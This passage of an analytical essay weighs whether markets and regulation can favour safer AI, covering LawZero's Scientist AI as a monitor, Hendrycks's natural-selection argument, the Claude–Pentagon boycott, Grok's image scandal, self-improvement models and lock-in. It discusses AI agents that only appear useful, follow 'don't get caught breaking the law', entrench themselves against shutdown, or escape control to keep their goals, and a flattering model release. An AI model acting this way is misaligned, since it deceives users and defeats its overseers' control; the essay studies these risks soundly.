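R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors that meet the training objective equally well. C is the most that training could multiply this share by accident. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they consider would take many wrong answers that fit together, which random errors would rarely produce. The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper also specifies what sorting facts from claims has to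 achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it.

LawZero has apparently not published any test of how well a Scientist AI performs, so nobody knows its alignment tax. LawZero's research page describes only theoretical work and an experiment in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity. The design implies some drawbacks. Its developers could not train the Predictor by rewarding it for getting results in the world, which is how other companies train agents. Each released answer takes at least three predictions, one for the question and two for the risk. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions and is not a conversational assistant, so a company that wanted an assistant would have to build it separately.

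Money has become less of an obstacle. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail* puts the initial donations at nearly $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. LawZero says Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, or roughly US$220 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. The promised total is more than the $180 million estimated earlier for one training run near the scale of a leading model, so LawZero could afford to test its design seriously, but not to compete for long with the largest companies.

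Scientist AI could become an add-on to agents such as Claude and Gemini, so it may not need to outcompete them. Be Giant reports that it will first be used to check these agents' actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI would still have to predict harm accurately and quickly, and the companies running the agents would need a reason to pay for it.

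### Whether competition favors selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition will favor unsafe AI even if some developers build safe systems. The argument applies natural selection to AI agents. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs three conditions, and Hendrycks expects AI to meet them all:

- **Variation.** Companies will use many agents with different goals and limits.
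- **Retention.** New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what worked.
- **Differential fitness.** Some agents will spread faster than others because more people use or copy them.

Harmful traits can help an agent spread. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it may earn its owner more money. An agent that only seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful. An agent that a company has built into its daily work is also harder to switch off, so selection can favor lock-in. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help the agent spread while harming people, whether or not the agent intends anything. Companies that refuse to use these agents will lose to those that do, and the most influential agents will end up selfish.

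A small advantage compounds quickly. Suppose 10 percent of agents are careless, and in each round of copying, companies make 20 percent more copies of a careless agent than of a careful one. Careless agents make up 41 percent of all agents after ten rounds and 81 percent after twenty.

Hendrycks sees this process in the history of AI. Programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks replaced them because they performed better, although nobody can fully explain how neural networks reach their answers. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property for performance. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, because developers deliberately chose neural networks for their abilities.

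Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but think this doesn't show that AI will become selfish. Domestic animals meet these conditions too, and breeders can select them for docility and obedience. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers foresee some of the effects of their changes, redesign whole systems at once, and borrow ideas from competitors. They conclude that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI, since customers may want obedient products. They agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision, as farm animals do when they go feral.

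The arithmetic above can support either side. If companies scrapped a quarter of the careless agents in each round, those agents would multiply only 0.9 times as fast as the careful ones (1.2 × 0.75), and their share would fall from 10 percent to under 4 percent after ten rounds. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which traits people select for in AI systems and whether people can see what they are getting. Breeders have given some bulldogs faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe, because buyers liked the look and the dogs bore the harm. OpenAI's flattering update, which test users liked, was a similar failure.

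Boudry and Friederich also draw analogies with aviation and nuclear power. Aviation is a favorable comparison because a crash kills the airline's own customers and is widely publicized. Nuclear power is less favorable because its accidents also harm people who aren't customers.

Apparently nobody has tested either argument by letting AI systems that differ only in safety compete for customers. Two events in early 2026 offer indirect evidence.

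### The boycott of ChatGPT

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract on Friday, February 27. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) values at $200 million. Some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States by Saturday.

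Sensor Tower estimates that US uninstalls of ChatGPT almost quadrupled that day. They stayed high over the next month, but the effect then faded. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were up 413 percent from a year earlier in March and 132 percent in April. ChatGPT also had more users to lose. *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow* (Shah, 2026) reports that its monthly users had grown 62 percent in a year. If the users covered by the uninstall figures grew at the same rate, each was about three times as likely to uninstall ChatGPT in March as a year earlier, but only 1.4 times as likely in April.

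Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, estimates each app's share of daily users. The table combines estimates from four months and also includes xAI's Grok.

| App | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | | | about 25% |
| Grok | 15.2% | | | |

Claude clearly gained, and it was still growing in April. The boycott's effect on ChatGPT is much harder to see. ChatGPT's share was almost 52 percent in September 2025, and March was its fourth monthly fall in a row, so much of the drop to 45.3 percent probably came in December and January, at about 3 points a month. Its share fell at the same rate from January to March, so the boycott may have affected where departing users went more than how many left.

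These users may not have left for a safer product. Neither company's model changed that weekend, and Axios reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's contract similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. Some people gave political reasons for leaving, such as a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump. Claude also got a lot of free publicity, and OpenAI had recently started showing ads in ChatGPT.

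*Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's safety mission and its commercial interests may coincide. S&P Global (2026) concludes more cautiously that a visible group of users follows how companies let others use their AI. The caution seems right, especially since one very large customer moved away from Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in its classified systems.

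### Grok's growth during a scandal

From late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. A researcher who tracked Grok's account for 24 hours in early January counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Some showed minors (Kantrowitz, 2026).

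Grok kept growing. Apptopia estimates that Grok's share of daily users rose from 12 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January. AIgazine (2026) reports Similarweb figures showing that monthly users rose from about 47 million to 60 million and downloads from 11 million to 16 million.

But Grok's share of US daily users had already grown by more than 10 points before the scandal, from 1.6 percent in January 2025. By Similarweb's count, January 2026 was its fourth month of growth in a row. The analyst Nate Elliott suspects that promotion on X was the main cause (*Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash*, The Star, 2026). Some people may have come for the image editing, others because Grok was in the news, and others may have left in disgust. The totals don't show how many people were in each group. The growth did not last, since Apptopia found in May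 that only Gemini and Claude had grown consistently in 2026.

The scandal shows that a company's product can seriously harm strangers without driving away its users, at least in the short run. The people in the photographs bore the harm, and because they were not Grok subscribers, they could not respond by canceling.

A company could isolate the effect of safety by randomly giving some customers a safer version of the same model at the same price, and telling only half of them about the difference. If the customers who weren't told stayed as often as those with the standard version, the safer version would have no noticeable drawback. If the customers who were told stayed more often than those who weren't, they would be rewarding safety itself.

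### Hidden harm and harm to strangers

Whether a market rewards safety depends on whether buyers can see the difference and whether they bear the harm.

| | Buyers can see the difference | Buyers cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers bear the harm | Wrong answers that users can check. Buyers have a reason to choose the better model. | Leaks of the buyer's own data. Audits can help. |
| Others bear the harm | Sexualized images of strangers. Liability or rules can help. | Undetected help with a cyberattack. Liability or rules need audits to work well. |

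When buyers cannot tell which products are safe, less safe products can drive out safer ones. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a safe assistant is worth $30 a month to its user and costs $24 to supply, while a less safe one is worth $20 and costs $18. If half the assistants are safe and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay $25 for any of them. A careful supplier then earns $1 a month per user and a careless one earns $7, so more suppliers become careless. Once fewer than 40 percent of assistants are safe, buyers will pay less than the $24 it costs to supply a safe one, and the careful suppliers leave.

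An audit that buyers trust fixes this. The careful supplier can then charge up to $30 and can afford to spend up to $6 per customer on proving that its assistant is safe. Zou's survey suggests that even information about privacy could be better.

Audits alone do little when outsiders bear the harm, because an informed buyer may still choose the dangerous product. Suppose a company can choose between a careless agent that causes outsiders $100 of harm each year and a careful one that causes $20 but costs $30 more. If the company pays for all the harm, the careful agent saves it $80 in damages, which more than covers the extra cost. If victims win compensation only a quarter of the time, the saving falls to $20, and the company will choose the careless agent. In this example, liability favors the careful agent only if victims recover more than three eighths of their losses. They may not, because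 someone who loses money in a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker. Audits and records of what a model did can make such claims easier to prove.

Liability is also a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law required it to carry $20 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be about $20 million a year, and an insurer could offer a discount for a safer model.

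The insurer would need a way to tell which model deserves the discount. Car insurers can use data from millions of past accidents, but nobody has such a record for AI disasters, and building one would require the very disasters the discount is meant to help prevent. Like nuclear regulators, insurers would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests and audits.

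## How long a later switch stays possible

ChatGPT, Llama and GitHub Copilot had early leads, and later rivals reduced all three. A safer AI system could probably still enter the market the same way today. That could change if AI systems take over AI research. The company with the best AI would then have the best researchers, which would build an even better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Up the Stack*, an August 2026 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, called it highly implausible that this would give one company a decisive lead, but much of the evidence on research automation appeared later.

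### When a lead grows by itself

Let A be the amount of research a company's AI can do, and suppose it grows like this:

dA/dt = A^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and p controls how much that speed depends on A. If p is 0, a better AI doesn't speed up research. If p is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's over time, in years, when the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1.

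| p | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 5.83 | 20.9 |

The ratio shrinks toward 1 when p is below 1, stays constant when p is 1, and grows without limit when p is above 1. With p at 1.5, the formula predicts that the leader's capability becomes infinite after about 17 months and the follower's 7 months later. Real growth would slow before that, but the gap could already be huge.

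In all three rows, the follower reaches the same levels as the leader a fixed number of months later. So we can't infer p from a report that one company is eight months behind another. If p is above 1, the capability gap created by an eight-month lag grows every year.

A follower can narrow the gap by copying the leader, which includes reading its papers, hiring its staff and imitating its products. Without copying, a small percentage gap widens at about (p − 1) times the growth rate. If p is 1.5 and capability is growing at 70 percent a year, the gap widens at 35 percent a year, and copying has to close it faster than that for the follower to catch up. If the growth rate quadruples, the required rate of copying does too.

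### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

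If AI caused any of this, p is above 0. Whether it is above 1 depends on how much A rose over the same period. If Anthropic's AI could do four times as much research as before, a doubled pace would mean p was 0.5. If it could do only 60 percent more, p would be about 1.5. Nobody has published how much A rose, and benchmark scores don't measure it directly.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. But not having observed such limits is weaker than having evidence that the pace will keep rising.

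Computing power could be such a bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for this, AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

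The formula also helps explain why people disagree about p. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress would rise with A^0.55. If the number of chips grew in step with A, progress would rise with A. When each unit of progress adds a fixed amount to A, these two cases give a p of 0.55 and 1. When each unit raises A by a fixed percentage, they give 1.55 and 2. So a runaway lead depends largely on whether improvements get harder to find as models get better, and nobody has settled that.

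OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more information about the company's own agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may not come from better agents.

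Success rates also varied widely by type of work. They were 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. This unevenness keeps p down, because the slowest necessary step limits the pace of research. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, the staff figure implies that the agents make research 32 percent faster, and the computing figure implies 17 percent. Both are far below the doubling at Anthropic, though the question was hypothetical.

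*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with popular forecasts. One projection from benchmark scores was that by September AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's own data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times lower. An 80 percent success rate is a strict standard for real work, where some tasks may be impossible for anyone. It is harder to dismiss Naam's other finding, that the length of tasks AI can complete at that rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That finding is a reason to doubt that p is far above 1, at least at OpenAI.

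### What followers can copy or rent

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that leading models have improved in recent years mainly through better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually assumed. LawZero could afford a $180 million training run of about 10^26 operations. The research before the final run costs more, and Kaplan still ranks computing power as perhaps the most important resource for that research.

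An algorithm is much easier to copy than a data center, so Kaplan's account suggests that followers can catch up quickly if they learn the leader's methods. Anthropic seems to agree, since it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". As automated research speeds up, followers will take longer to copy the leading companies' methods if those companies keep more of them secret.

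By Nagle and Yue's count, the usual delay before open-weight models catch up fell from 27 weeks to 13 in 2025. In the model above, the delay stays fixed without copying, so a shrinking delay suggests that followers were copying or had increased their spending. But the 13 weeks are counted from a model's public release, so they leave out the time when companies use their best models internally. The same delay also matters more when capability grows faster. A 13-week lead makes the leader 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, but twice as capable if it doubles every 13 weeks.

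A follower that can rent the leader's AI may not have to copy it. If the follower could use the leader's best model for all its research, on the same scale, it would improve by the same amount each year as the leader. The ratio between them would then shrink whatever the value of p. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, a laboratory with 100 researchers working 250 days a year would pay $60 million a year. LawZero's promised US$220 million would cover more than three years of that.

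That price may not last. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that OpenAI's use of coding agents has recently grown so fast that three more months at the same rate would raise its bill to $480 million a year. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, notes that the leading companies' own researchers also get new models earlier. A safer rival might be harmed most if the leaders stopped selling their best models.

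An agreed limit on capability would also help followers, because they could keep improving while the leader waited. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki later proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their AI. One basis for the limits would be pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that this one leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company could stay under the limit and still pull ahead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes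 publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power. Those figures would at least make a growing lead easier to notice.

### Whether early outcomes could last indefinitely

A runaway lead could matter far beyond the AI market. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make some outcomes of this century last as long as civilization does. He uses "lock-in" for any event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely, whether or not anyone faces a switching cost.

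Rulers have always lost control eventually because they die, their successors want different things, and their institutions gradually change. MacAskill describes how a government could use advanced AI to prevent this. It could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies in many places, and regularly reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or leave behind AI copies of themselves. People could choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children. They might also alter their own minds so they could never give up a belief.

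Outside shocks would become rarer too. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. One country or alliance might become too powerful for anyone to challenge. Or defense might become so much easier than attack that every power kept what it had, including other star systems.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. Rulers who were secure for 10 years could use the time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to change course could therefore come well before permanent control was technically possible.

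Many people object that history has always kept changing, so the effects of early choices eventually fade. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet always comes to rest. The analogy shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it does not show that history will settle soon.

Escape velocity is also harder to reach than you would expect from the numbers 10, 20 and 40. If rulers have a 10 percent chance of losing control in each period, they have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and they will eventually lose control. If the risk starts at 10 percent but halves each period, they have an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. So they would have to keep getting better at removing threats, and quickly.

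The AI enforcer is another weak point in MacAskill's scenario, because it would have to keep its goal for thousands of years. Developers may learn to build reliable systems, but this would take far more reliability than anyone has achieved. OpenAI, for example, mistakenly released a flattering version of GPT-4o even after testing it. If the enforcer failed, the choice would not necessarily reopen, since an AI that escaped control might entrench its own goals.

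People could accept that some choices will last but doubt that they know which ones are good. MacAskill's case for acting now requires effects that last and whose value people can predict. This objection is weaker for safer AI designs than for questions such as which country should lead, because few people want a dangerous design to become permanent.

MacAskill's estimates are personal judgments, and the more distant mechanisms are speculative. But his argument seems to matter here because regulators, large customers and new technologies helped dislodge incumbents in the earlier cases, and he describes a world in which all three could lose the power to do so.

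### Liability or bans

If a later switch might become impossible, regulators have to decide how much to do before anyone knows which design is dangerous. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models that decision with two technologies, A and B, over two periods. Some industries suit A better and others suit B. Researchers choose which technology to improve, and each success adds a fixed amount to its quality. Each technology has the same chance, at most one half, of harming outsiders. People find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show.

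Without regulation, most researchers work on whichever technology is ahead, because success there pays more. Even if neither technology is harmful, society would be better off if fewer did. Moving a few researchers to the neglected technology would raise its chance of success more than it would lower the leader's.

Gans shows that if A turns out to be harmful, it can be better to keep improving A until its benefits exceed the harm than to move research to B. Suppose each improvement adds 10 and the harm subtracts 15. A has had one improvement and B none. One more success would make A worth 20 − 15 = 5. A first success would make B worth 10 if it is safe and −5 if it isn't. B is the better target only if its chance of being harmful is below one third.

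Gans then compares four policies for a technology that has proved harmful. A ban on further research does worst, because people keep using the existing harmful version. A ban on use does better. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because it lets people use an improved version whose benefits outweigh the harm. Making companies pay for harm after it happens does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes them cautious about a technology whose dangers are still uncertain, while the tax applies only once a technology has proved harmful.

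The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the harm in the example were above 20, even two improvements could not make A worthwhile, and the case for a ban would be much stronger. Gans allows for companies that cannot pay the full damages, but assumes that somebody can identify the harm and who caused it. The earlier examples of cyberattacks and uninsured disasters showed that this assumption may often be false for AI.

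Gans also assumes that every user can switch technology freely in the second period, and leaves irreversible adoption to other work. This assumption removes the main problem for a safer design that arrives late, so the model fits markets such as model access better than workplaces that use many AI agents.

Gans notes that governments replaced leaded gasoline and the refrigerant freon after their harms became clear, even though the substitutes cost more at first. Regulation promoted both research on the substitutes and their use. The switch to electric cars has taken far longer. People have known for decades that gasoline cars pollute more, but a significant shift began only recently.

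### When slower adoption pays

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) deals with adoption that is hard to undo. As Gans describes the model, society chooses between an old technology and a new one that may cause damage, and people can learn about the danger of the new one without using it. In the main version, the damage is greater when the new technology is more productive.

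An invented example shows why irreversibility favors waiting. A new AI system brings benefits of 10 a year for ten years, but has a 20 percent chance of also causing harm of 30 a year. Using it everywhere for a year would reveal whether it causes this harm. The figures are expected totals over the ten years.

| Plan | If users can stop later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere now | 76 | 40 |
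| Wait a year while research reveals any harm | 72 | 72 |
| Use it for a tenth of the work for a year, which reveals any harm | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| The same trial, with a 10 percent chance of revealing harm | 68.8 | 39.6 |

If users can stop, adopting immediately is slightly better, because the benefits lost in a year's delay outweigh the expected harm from a year's use. If they can't stop, waiting is better by 32. Doubling both the benefits and the harm would double this advantage to 64. A more powerful technology can therefore justify more caution, as long as its dangers grow with its usefulness.

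The last row uses Gans's assumption that a technology used for a tenth of the work has a tenth of the chance of revealing its harm. Under that assumption, a small trial is no better than adopting the system everywhere. Waiting without learning anything is worse than either, because it loses a year's expected benefit. Introducing AI agents slowly therefore makes sense only if companies and regulators use the time to look for problems that ordinary use would not quickly reveal.

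### The value of a second path

Regulators can also prepare for a later switch by paying to keep another design under development. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that in five years the leading AI design starts causing $5 billion of harm a year. A government that began work on a replacement then would need eight years. If it had already spent $300 million a year on one, or $1.5 billion in total, it would need only two. Either way, the replacement has an even chance of working. The early start saves six years of harm, so its expected value is:

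0.2 × 0.5 × 6 × $5 billion = $3 billion

Funding a safer design would be worth $3 billion, twice what it costs the government. But if switching costs kept half of the work on the old design, the value would fall to $1.5 billion and the government would only break even. Money for a safer design and rules that make switching easier are therefore worth more together than separately.

Safety research on the leading design competes with the second path, as Gans's result suggests. If such research had a 60 percent chance of removing the harm as soon as it appeared, the replacement would matter only in the other 40 percent of cases. The value of the second path would then fall to $1.2 billion, less than it costs. If the harm were $10 billion a year, the second path would be worth $2.4 billion, more than it costs.

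These figures assume that the two efforts fail for unrelated reasons. A second design that learned from the same data by the same methods might fail exactly when fixes to the first one had failed. A design built on different principles, such as Scientist AI, is therefore better insurance than another version of today's models.

The cost of the second path also depends on p. If leads shrink on their own, or followers can copy or rent what the leaders have, a steady $300 million a year may be enough to keep a replacement within reach. If p is above 1 and the leaders keep their methods and best models to themselves, a design funded at that level falls further behind every year. The government would then have to spend more each year or limit how far ahead the leaders could get.
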